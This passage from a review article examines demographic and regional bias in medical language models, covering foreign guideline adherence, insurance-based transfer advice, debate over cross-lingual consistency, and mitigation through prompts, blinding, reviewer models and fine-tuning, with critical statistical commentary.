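An English question with no location gives a model little reason to choose France, so the first result isn't much of a fault. The second is more worrying, because very few people who ask a medical question in French work in an American hospital. (They might work in Montreal or Dakar, so French alone doesn't settle which guideline is right.)

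Next, the researchers named the guideline they wanted. The table shows how many of the 30 cases each model got right.

| Model | American guideline | Other guideline | Other, with web search | Other, with its full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |

All three models could apply a foreign guideline fairly well when given its text. Their errors came mostly from not having learned the guideline's contents or failing to retrieve them. Such errors are harder to spot than a refusal, because a doctor who asks for the French guideline and gets a fluent answer will assume the answer is correct.

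MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, did even worse. It followed the named guideline in 15 of 30 cases when the guideline was American and in 1 of 30 when it wasn't.

The guidelines conflict in all 30 cases, so the results don't mean that 90% of the imaging advice a French doctor gets is wrong for France. Every conflict involved an American guideline, and the models may simply follow whichever guideline other texts discuss most. A set of British-French conflicts could test this. The three main models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

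The French and Chinese models leaned toward American practice as much as the American one did, which Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute to the training text that all developers share. Their test included no Chinese guidelines, though. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could correctly name the guideline behind their advice. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most regions but not for mainland China, so a developer's home country seems to matter, at least in China. No model named the right document more than 60% of the time for any country or international body.

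*Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (2025) reports that giving models non-English excerpts can shift their answers toward locally relevant information. This fits the French results, where the guideline's text had a much larger effect than a French question alone, which changed little.

### Local groups and local reasons

The groups that face discrimination also differ between countries. An audit might need to vary the patient's caste in India, or migration status in a Gulf state. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* used categories that matter in China, such as health insurance and whether the patient is Han or from an ethnic minority.

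Insurance had the clearest effect on treatment advice. Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and Baichuan recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases, although Qwen accounted for most of it. The gaps for ethnicity (1.1 points) and income (0.8) were much smaller, and the pattern for ethnicity varied from case to case.

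The researchers read these transfers as a sign of refusal to treat. They argue that Chinese patients can see a specialist without a family doctor's permission, so a hospital has little medical reason to send someone elsewhere but may have a financial one if the patient can't pay. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require answers that include where the patient should go and why, because a transfer to a cheaper public hospital is very different from one to a specialist center.

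The three models' use of advanced scans did not differ significantly by any patient trait, whereas the models in the Mount Sinai study ordered more CT and MRI scans for rich patients. Changing a trait did alter how high the three models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently had worse results. In one panic attack case, Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three for 98% of patients with a primary school education and only 31% of those with a degree.

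When asked to invent patients, the models produced different demographic mixes. Ernie made 79% of its patients with high blood pressure male, while the true share in China is 42%. Ethnic minorities make up about 10% of real patients with the condition, but they were 20% of Qwen's invented patients and none of Baichuan's. The study's summary says that the models consistently overrepresented educated and wealthy patients, but Ernie underrepresented them for high blood pressure and diabetes.

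The three Chinese models erred in different directions despite being trained on much of the same Chinese text, so it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese models share a single bias, or that American models do. The versions tested were older and lighter, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Although the study localized the patients, its 19 diagnostic cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its standard was the diagnoses American experts preferred. A fuller test would use cases from Chinese hospitals and have Chinese doctors decide what good care looks like there.

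### Should the answer be the same everywhere?

Researchers disagree about what a fair model should do across languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research into two camps that rarely engage with each other.

The first camp wants models to give consistent answers. It argues that medical facts don't depend on the language of the question, so a model that answers differently in Hindi and English must be wrong in at least one of them. Most multilingual tests are based on this view by default. They use translated questions with the original answer key, usually because writing new questions for every country costs too much. One such study concluded that people are better off asking in English. *HealMed* and the cultural cue study also treat consistency as correct, although in the cultural cue study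 a clinician confirmed that the answer should stay the same.

The second camp wants adaptation, on the grounds that good care varies from place to place. Even for osteoporosis, a common and well-studied disease, American guidelines estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about 10 facts about the patient, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. Good advice in one country can therefore lose marks under an answer key from another. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. It lost marks on HealthBench, a widely used set of scoring rules from OpenAI, because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

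The two views would judge the same behavior differently.

| What the model does | Consistency | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how a drug works differently in Hindi and in English | Error | Error |
| Recommends the American choice of scan in Lille, in both languages | No fault | Bias |
| Gives Indian women different dietary advice from American women | Error | Good care |

Some clinical questions have the same answer in every country, such as how a drug works, while others may not, such as the age at which screening starts. According to Bui and colleagues, no existing test separates the questions that should have one answer from those that shouldn't. Without such a test, neither a difference between a model's answers in two languages nor the lack of one shows whether the model is biased.

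Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two views. About 80% of the anthropologists preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Researchers who build language models leaned slightly toward consistency. Language models told to answer as medical professionals would chose consistency 84% of the time, so asking models is a poor substitute for asking people.

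The wording of the survey may have led some doctors to favor consistency. The adaptation option said that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language the user writes in. A doctor could think that advice should fit the patient's country and still reject that statement, because a user's language often doesn't show which country they are in. A question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

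Adapting advice to language alone also comes close to the stereotyping that earlier tests were designed to catch. Suppose a model assumes that anyone who writes in Swahili lives far from an MRI scanner, and so leaves the scan out of its advice. That might be sensible for a patient in a village, but a patient in a well-equipped Nairobi hospital would get worse care because of their language. If the user or the hospital tells the model where the patient is and what care is available, the model doesn't have to infer either from the language.

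Local practice isn't always good practice either. Africa Health Check, a test built around African herbal medicine, faults models for defaulting to Western drugs, but a remedy's popularity doesn't show that it works. Advice that ignores a local guideline could also still help the patient. Bazerbachi and colleagues point to early evidence from Kenya that a model's support reduced diagnostic errors even when it didn't strictly follow local guidelines. Studies comparing how patients fare under consistent and adapted advice would do more to settle the argument than more translated exam questions, but Bui and colleagues found no such studies.

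## Mitigation by instructions, hidden identity and outside checks

A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions, hide details about the patient or check the answers. Until recently, few researchers tested whether these methods work. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that only 7 of 24 studies published by July 2024 had tried to reduce bias, 4 of them by changing the prompt. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities, but most of them dealt with tasks other than decisions about care, such as making invented patients more diverse or removing gender bias from legal text.

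### Four changes to the prompt

The methods that researchers have tested since then take only a few words or a simple program:

- **Ignoring identity.** The fairness prompt in *EQUITRIAGE* includes the line "Do NOT let patient demographics (age, gender, race, name) influence your clinical judgment."
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The prompt tells the model to identify the complaint, look for abnormal vital signs, consider what resources the patient will need, and only then choose a level.
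- **Attention to equity.** One such prompt asks the model to "account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities, LGBTQ+ patients".
- **Blinding.** A program deletes the line "Patient: Keisha, 59-year-old female" and replaces "she" with "they" before the model receives the case.

Young and Matthews tested all of these except the equity prompt on their triage cases, in which each patient appears once as a woman and once as a man. The table shows the share of pairs in which the rating changed and, in brackets, the net shift per 1,000 pairs, calculated from the published ratios. A plus sign means the woman more often got the less urgent rating, and a minus sign means the man did.

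| Model | Ordinary prompt | Ignore identity | Step by step | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (+17) | 11.7% (+6) | 11.6% (0) | 0.5% (0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (+44) | 11.3% (+41) | 57.5% (+86) | 11.9% (0) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% (+5) | 38.1% (−42) | 46.9% (−35) | 4.8% (0) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% (−5) | 34.3% (+8) | 46.9% (+9) | 13.5% (−5) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (−18) | 48.9% (−10) | 63.9% (−34) | 63.5% (−3) |

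### Telling the model to ignore identity

The fairness instruction hardly helped DeepSeek, the model with the largest bias against women. Gemini still changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, but the changes became more balanced, and its net shift fell from 17 to 6 per 1,000 pairs. The flip rate alone does not show this improvement.

The same instruction seems to have created a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano. Its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and it went from slightly favoring men to favoring women by 42 per 1,000 pairs, almost as much as DeepSeek had favored men.

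Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction draws the model's attention to the traits it is supposed to ignore. That could explain GPT-4.1 Nano's new bias, but it explains Mistral's results less well. Mistral's flip rate also rose sharply, to 34.3%, but its answers changed almost equally in both directions, so the longer prompt may simply have made them less stable. Running identical cases twice under the fairness instruction would show how much of the increase was noise.

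A similar instruction wasn't enough in the children's triage study by Aljohani and colleagues either. MedGemma-27B-Text still changed most of its ratings when the researchers added a line about race or language.

The most encouraging results come from a small epilepsy study. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote two cases, each in two versions, and gave them to six models. In the diagnostic case, a patient has collapsed three times with shaking, loss of consciousness and incontinence, and the brain scan and brain-wave recording are normal. One version describes a male banker from Texas, and the other describes an undocumented woman from Mexico who "smells terrible" and wears dirty clothes. In the treatment case, a patient has had a seizure despite taking medication, and the question is whether to change the medication.

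The researchers then added a request to "think about the most likely diagnosis after all irrelevant facts are removed", with equivalent wording for the treatment case. They ran every prompt ten times, counting epilepsy as the correct diagnosis and a change of medication as the correct treatment.

Across the six models, the average gap in correct diagnoses between the richer and poorer patient fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and the gap for treatment fell from 25 to 8. Individual models differed widely from these averages, as the diagnostic results show.

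| Model | Banker correct: before → after | Undocumented woman correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 80% | 0% → 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% → 100% | 30% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |

The extra sentence worked very well for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Grok's gap also disappeared, but mainly because Grok began to misdiagnose the banker. The gap widened in the other three models, although with ten runs a change from 0% to 20% could easily be due to chance.

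The two versions also differ in sex. Seizures that look epileptic but have psychological causes are more common in women, so there might be a medical reason for a model to consider them more often for the woman. Bhansali and colleagues also didn't test an unrelated sentence of the same length, so some of the improvement may come from asking the model to reconsider. With only one case per task, the study shows that a single sentence can make a large difference, but not how often it will help.

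### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

With step-by-step reasoning, agreement with the nurses' ratings fell in all five models, by between 0.13 (Mistral) and 0.59 (Gemini) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The flip rate, which Young and Matthews had expected to fall, rose sharply in every model except Gemini.

DeepSeek's net shift against women roughly doubled, from 44 to 86 per 1,000 pairs, even though the ratio of women to men among the patients with the less urgent rating fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The net shift grew because the model changed its answer almost five times as often.

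Young and Matthews think the models gave overly urgent ratings because they treated each risk factor they listed as another reason for concern. Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, the level for resuscitation, compared with 17% for the nurses.

A figure that extreme could also come from an error in extracting the ratings from the replies. The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so some may have stopped before the final line, which gives the level. A program looking for a number might then have picked up the "1" that begins the first step. Gemini's flip rate also looks suspicious, because its few ratings other than level 1 fell almost at random. Two unrelated sets of ratings, each with 93% at level 1, would differ in about 13% of pairs, and Gemini's differed in 11.6%. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether the problem was in the model or the program.

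The result doesn't mean that reasoning always increases bias. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and Young and Matthews say that a prompt tied more closely to the triage scale might do better. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with stigmatizing notes, longer reasoning reduced the effect of the doctor's wording.

### Asking for attention to equity

An equity prompt asks the model to think about disadvantaged groups, which is nearly the opposite of telling it to ignore identity. Mardian and Liu (August 2026) measured a side effect of such prompts in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They gave 47 models 2,000 medical questions, each in four versions. One version had no added instruction, and the other three ended with an irrelevant instruction, a neutral one about evidence-based reasoning, or an equity instruction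 of similar length.

The equity instruction raised the share of answers that brought up a demographic detail, such as race or income, that the question hadn't mentioned. The share was 0.7% with no added instruction and 33.1% with the equity instruction. It rose in all 47 models, and the irrelevant instruction had no such effect. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording.

The added details changed who the patient was in only a small share of cases, although Mardian and Liu describe them as rewriting the patient's identity. About 91% of the details were general statements about a population, and most were accurate and left the answer unchanged. A model that mentions minorities when asked to account for disparities affecting them has followed the instruction. A stricter second check confirmed that the model had assigned a trait to the patient in only 0.7% of answers to the equity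 prompt.

The equity instruction can also cause wrong answers, which matter more than unnecessary remarks. In one example, without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a 40-year-old woman with silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid. With the instruction, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis instead. Mardian and Liu estimate that an added detail changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, and that 99.8% of those changes were to a wrong answer.

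The 99.8% figure is hard to believe because the models got about 27% of the questions wrong without any added instruction, so some of the changes should have corrected an error. The model that judged the responses may have attributed an answer to the demographic remark mainly when that answer was wrong. The fall in overall accuracy, from 72.8% to 72.0%, is a more reliable measure of the harm.

The study also doesn't test whether equity prompts reduce bias. To test that, researchers would need to give models the prompt with paired vignettes and see whether the gap between patients narrows.

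### What blinding does to a paired test

Blinding seems to have mixed results in the *EQUITRIAGE* table. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, while DeepSeek's stayed near 12% and Nemotron's rose to 63.5%. Young and Matthews conclude that blinding reduces sensitivity to gender in some models and increases it in others.

The two versions of a patient differ only in name, sex and pronouns. Blinding removes all three, so the model receives the same text twice, and any difference between its ratings can't be due to the patient's sex. The flip rate under blinding therefore measures the model's baseline instability, or how often its rating changes on identical text.

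Gemini's rate of 0.5% is close to the 0.4% that Young and Matthews found when they reran unchanged cases. DeepSeek gave identical texts different ratings about one time in eight, even at temperature 0. Its flip rate was almost the same when the texts differed, so most of those flips were probably noise too. Nemotron gave inconsistent ratings for nearly two-thirds of the blinded cases, which is reason enough not to use it for triage. These noise rates are estimates, since a model's ratings may be more or less consistent when the case includes the patient's age and sex.

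The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Blinding turned DeepSeek's two-to-one split against women into an even one, and the blinded results for all five models were consistent with an even split. This confirms that the program removed every trace of the swap, because when two texts are identical, it's arbitrary which one counts as the woman's.

Blinding prevents a model from reacting to the sex label, but the paired test can't show whether a blinded model treats real women and men fairly. Their charts differ in other ways, and some of those differences might lead the model to underrate the urgency of one group's cases. To test this, researchers could take women and men who later needed intensive care and compare the share of each group that the blinded model had rated urgent.

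### Keeping the patient's age

Full blinding also removed age, which a triage nurse needs. Young and Matthews therefore tested a version that removed the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek still showed a ratio of 1.25 against women, compared with 1.00 under full blinding. They conclude that age contributes to the bias.

However, the two figures come from different comparisons. The full-blinding test compared two blinded texts, while the age-preserving test compared a blinded text with the original, which still stated the patient's name and sex. The 1.25 probably reflects DeepSeek's reaction to the sex label in the original. If Young and Matthews had blinded both texts and kept the age in each, the texts would have been identical again, and the ratio should have been close to 1.00. The result gives no good reason to hide a patient's age.

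Full blinding lowered agreement with the nurses by 0.01 for Gemini, 0.04 for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.23 for Nemotron. Young and Matthews had set 0.05 as the largest drop they would accept. Removing age may explain some of the drop. The nurses' own ratings may also have been biased, so lower agreement with them does not necessarily mean worse decisions.

The test probably understates the harm of hiding sex, because Young and Matthews left out pregnancy-related cases. Under the triage criteria in one widely used Boston dataset, a possible ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding) puts a patient at level 2. A model given "abdominal pain" without the patient's age or sex can't apply that rule. According to the systematic review, removing sex can remove clinically important information.

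A sensible compromise for triage would be to remove the name and race, keep the age, and replace the sex label with the relevant medical fact, such as whether the patient could be pregnant. That wouldn't work for every decision, because some diseases and drug doses depend on sex in other ways.

### Proxies that blinding leaves behind

The *EQUITRIAGE* cases were easy to blind because the patient's identity was on one line. Real notes contain many proxies for identity, such as a prostate operation, a contraceptive pill or a remark about the patient's husband. A program that deletes names and pronouns would miss these proxies, and deleting every proxy would remove much of the medical history.

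Other proxies hint at race or income. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 details that shouldn't determine urgency, such as insurance, missed appointments and where the patient lives. Each had a favorable and an unfavorable version, such as private insurance and no insurance. Zhang added them to 220 emergency visits and asked GPT-4o mini for a triage level. For about three-quarters of the details, the average rating differed significantly between the two versions. Others moved the rating in the same direction whichever version Zhang used, perhaps because the model reacted to the added text itself.

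Young and Matthews cite this study as evidence that proxies cause bias after identity is removed. But Zhang's prompts stated each patient's race, gender and age, so the study doesn't show what a model does with a blinded case. Some details could also matter medically. In one unfavorable version, the patient had left the hospital within the past two weeks, which might reasonably worry a nurse.

Ambulance arrival shows how a proxy could produce a racial gap. In the Boston records, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, and GPT-4o mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity. Suppose 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients arrive by ambulance, and that this detail raises the chance of an urgent rating by 10 percentage points. The model would then rate White patients urgent one percentage point more often, even if race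 had no direct effect on its ratings. Deleting the detail would close that gap, but could make the ratings less accurate if patients who arrive by ambulance are in fact sicker.

### Asking another model

A second model could review the first one's answer before anyone acts on it, but there is little evidence on how well this works for clinical bias. Mardian and Liu scored their experiment in a similar way, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeling every response and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking the ones that might have changed the answer or described the patient wrongly. A hospital could copy this by having a cheap model flag suspicious answers for a stronger model or a clinician.

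Such a reviewer can only catch bias that is visible in the answer. If a model puts a woman with chest pain at level 3 and gives a plausible medical explanation, nothing in the text shows that it would have put a man at level 2. The reviewer would need to rate the case independently, preferably from a blinded copy.

Taking a vote among several models reduces random errors, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose each of three models has a 60% chance of rating a man urgent and a 40% chance of rating an otherwise identical woman urgent. If their errors are independent, the majority will rate the man urgent 65% of the time and the woman 35%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30. Voting helps in clear cases. If the chances are 98% and 93%, the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 1.

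Real models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. SmarterArticles describes an experiment with teams of models in which letting the models confer did not cancel out the shift toward rating Black patients as more urgent.

Another option is to have the same model rate each case with the patient described as a woman and again as a man, then take the most common answer. Young and Matthews propose this method but report no results for it. With only two ratings, there is no most common answer when they differ, so a hospital would need a rule for ties.

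The safest rule is to use the more urgent of the two ratings. With DeepSeek, that would raise the urgency of about 82 in 1,000 women and 38 in 1,000 men, and both versions of a patient would get the same result apart from random variation. It would double the number of requests and send more patients to the front of the queue. If too many patients are rated urgent, the sickest ones wait longer, so a hospital should test the rule on its own mix of cases first.

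### Auditing the system a hospital actually uses

The *EQUITRIAGE* results strongly support auditing a model together with its settings, its prompt and the service that runs it. GPT-4.1 Nano was close to neutral under an ordinary prompt but clearly biased against men under a fairness prompt. An audit using the ordinary prompt would have missed this bias at a hospital that used the fairness prompt. Hospitals should repeat their audits whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits the prompt.

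A paired audit doesn't need to be very large. With the flip rates in this study, about 500 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a net shift as large as DeepSeek's, and about 3,200 pairs would do the same for Gemini's. The hospital can use past cases, so no patient is at risk. Studying each complaint separately would require more pairs, but it is worthwhile because DeepSeek's and Gemini's bias was most one-sided for chest pain.

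Young and Matthews recommend that hospitals keep running paired tests after they introduce a model and track the flip rate for each group of patients. Hospitals should also track the net direction of the flips. DeepSeek's flip rate was about 12% with or without blinding, so that number alone would not have distinguished a biased system from one from which the patient's sex was hidden.

They also want a clinician to confirm every level 1 or level 2 rating. That would catch patients whom the model rates too urgent, but it would miss undertriage. A woman with a heart attack whom the model wrongly puts at level 3 would get no extra check. It would be better to review level 3 ratings too, at least for complaints such as chest pain, where a missed emergency is most dangerous.

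Young and Matthews also suggest recording each recommendation with the staff's final decision, and returning to ordinary triage when the model and the clinicians often disagree. The records would show whether staff correct the model's mistakes equally for women and men. But a model that shares the clinicians' biases will agree with them, so the hospital should also check what happened to the patients.

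### The US rule on decision support tools

In the United States, looking for this kind of bias is partly a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools".

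According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers both software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts, so it includes a language model that a hospital uses to support triage. Organizations that use such tools in care must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care*.

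This part of the rule, section 92.210, still appears to be in force as of late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and states that the others remain in force. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability, as well as the sex discrimination protections that the court left in place.

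A later change may weaken the rule in practice. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, reports that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

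The effect of this on section 92.210 is unclear. Hospitals rarely choose a model to discriminate, so a standard that requires intent would be hard to apply to racial bias that arises through a proxy such as ambulance arrival. Title VI doesn't cover sex, so the July change doesn't directly affect a bias like DeepSeek's against women.

The rule also omits some of the traits for which researchers have found the largest differences. Housing and income are not on its list of protected traits, and the court removed the rule's protection for gender identity. A hospital could comply with the rule and still use a model that treats homeless or transgender patients differently.

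Hospitals have little official help in choosing a test. The systematic review cites a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that none included an evaluation of fairness across patient groups. In June the health sector asked the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). In August the FDA was still collecting opinions on how to regulate generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

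Young and Matthews also point to a federal transparency requirement for algorithms in certified health software. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that a later rule, from October 2026, removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises another seven. A hospital that plans to rely on a supplier's disclosures should check which ones are still required.

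## Mitigation by training and by changing internal signals

Anyone who can change the model itself has two more ways to reduce bias. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers depend less on who the patient is. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

A training example from *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate the main training methods. A 55-year-old arrives at the emergency department with acute chest pain, and the question is which test to do. One version uses only the word "patient", another uses "woman", and a third describes an Asian woman with a history of homelessness. All three patients need an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

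### Fine-tuning on paired cases

The most direct method is to train the model on every version of the case with the same correct answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "ECG", a probability of 90% for the unlabeled patient and 60% for the homeless woman. The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the losses are 0.11 and 0.51 respectively. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, and changes them more where the loss is larger. Over many cases, both probabilities should approach 100% and the gap should shrink.

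*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early attempt at this. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz collected 1,734 cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a medical journal's series of difficult cases with four possible answers each. After excluding topics such as pregnancy, they wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions and added five ethnic backgrounds. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its accuracy for each group and its accuracy on the version that left out gender or ethnicity.

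| Patient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Man | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0. But results for Black patients went from the best of any ethnic group to the worst, and the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 6 points to 8. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce one bias while introducing another.

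That may be right, but there is little evidence for either part of the claim. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 questions per ethnic group, which would make 2.5 points about five questions. If a tenth of the answers differed between two versions by chance, the gap would typically move by about 2 points. The success with gender is also doubtful, because results for both men and women ended up worse than for the gender-neutral patient. Every figure is relative to an unlabeled patient, so the table doesn't show whether training made the model more or less accurate overall.

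Benkirane and colleagues also trained the model to write explanations and scored how masculine or feminine the explanations' wording was. For female patients, the score fell from 3.02 to 0.13, where 0 is neutral. In cardiology cases, the wording became more masculine. No clinician judged whether the explanations had improved.

They compared fine-tuning with debiasing prompts, which had mixed effects on other models. One prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by almost 4 points for both men and women, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

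### Rewarding the better of two answers

General medical training doesn't seem to remove bias. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, tested eight models, three of them trained on medical or scientific text, on pain relief, referrals, scans and nurses' perceptions of patients. They found no significant differences in overall tests across groups, but they found some when comparing two groups at a time. Palmyra-Med offered pain relief to Hispanic women with chronic cancer pain more often than to four other groups, while Meditron, another medical model, offered it to Hispanic women less often for three kinds of pain.

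Chance could explain much of this. Four racial groups and two sexes make eight demographic groups, which form 28 pairs. Comparing each pair across eight models and five kinds of pain gives 1,120 comparisons, and about 56 should have a p-value below 0.05 even if no model is biased. The audit gives little reason to think that medical training helps, but it doesn't prove that the training does harm.

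The same researchers then tried to reduce the bias with preference training, which shows a model two answers and makes the better one more likely. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, describe a way to do this without people ranking the answers. With the chest pain case, it would work like this:

1. A "teacher" model, here Google's Gemini, answers the unlabeled question: "Do an ECG immediately."
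2. A program picks an identity at random, and the teacher adds it to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice. One reply recommends an immediate ECG, and the other suggests arranging shelter first.
4. Another program measures which reply is closer in meaning to the teacher's. The ECG reply wins.
5. Training makes the winning reply more likely and the losing one less likely.

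The loss for the last step is:

loss = −log σ(*βw* − *βl* − *γ*)

Here *w* and *l* are the average log-probabilities per token of the winning and losing replies. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *β* sets the scale, and *γ* is the lead the winning reply should have. Suppose *β* is 2 and *γ* is 0.5. If *w* is −0.9 and *l* is −0.7, the model slightly favors the losing reply, and the loss is 1.24. If training raises *w* to −0.6 and lowers *l* to −1.0, the loss falls to 0.55.

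Poulain and colleagues applied this method to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,500 medical questions that experts and AI systems had written to provoke biased answers. Before training, OpenBioLLM, a medical model, had gaps between groups of more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions about scans, with the largest reaching 35 points. After training, the largest gap on each question, averaged across questions, fell for every model on both the pain and treatment cases. Significant differences in how the models rated patients also disappeared. Accuracy on 500 questions about research abstracts did not fall much.

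The method worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher, so much of the benefit seems to come from training the model to match its own answer to the unlabeled question, and less from copying a better model.

The winning reply isn't necessarily fairer, as Poulain and colleagues acknowledge, because both replies may be fair or both unfair. Some of the improvement may also come from the model becoming more confident in saying yes, which would shrink the gaps in the pain test because every patient in it should get pain relief. Training a second copy on the same questions with no identities added would show how much the paired design contributes.

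Preference training can also make bias worse. Outside medicine, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that standard training with a reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness, increased the differences between paired users, partly because the reward model itself reacted to identity in the prompt. The paper's proposed remedy, scoring the answers for both users as replies to the same prompt, made open-ended answers more consistent and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The increase supports the suspicion that feedback training can add bias, although nobody has shown that it caused the medical differences in earlier studies.

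### Bringing paired patients closer together

Contrastive training adjusts a model so that the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent cases inside it are closer together for similar cases and farther apart for different ones. If a model represents two patients in almost the same way, it should make the same decision for both.

EquityGuard, the method that Ji and colleagues built, compares three versions of each case. For chest pain, the loss is:

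loss = max(0, 1 + *d*(patient, woman) − *d*(patient, homeless Asian woman))

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors. With cosine distance, the researchers' example of a suitable measure, 0 means the vectors point the same way and 1 means they are unrelated. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 0.9. Training can reduce the loss by moving the woman's vector closer to the unlabeled patient's, which is the aim. It can also do so by moving the homeless woman's vector away, and the loss doesn't reach zero until that vector's distance is at least 1.

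Pushing the homeless woman's case away seems wrong for a fairness method, because she has the same chest pain and needs the same test. A patient with a sprained ankle would be a better case to push away. The contrastive loss has only a tenth of the weight of the ordinary task loss, which probably limits the damage.

Ji and colleagues tested EquityGuard on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. One task, scored from 0 to 100%, was to rank clinical trials by how well they suited a patient. Across labels of race and sex, the gap between Llama's best and worst scores fell from 4.9 points to 0.7 after training. But before training, Llama scored 72.6% with "Asian", 69.2% with "East Asian" and 68.9% with "South Asian". Gaps that large between overlapping labels suggest much of what EquityGuard removed was sensitivity to wording.

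The results for social circumstances were much less even.

| Descriptor | Llama: before → after | Mistral: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT+ | 57.4% → 65.6% | 66.9% → 63.3% |
| Low income | 81.3% → 89.8% | 73.4% → 56.7% |
| Unemployed | 83.4% → 87.4% | 70.7% → 75.5% |
| Disabled | 79.1% → 59.9% | 50.4% → 56.9% |
| Illiterate | 58.5% → 64.0% | 57.9% → 61.0% |
| Homeless | 66.8% → 71.3% | 65.4% → 68.8% |

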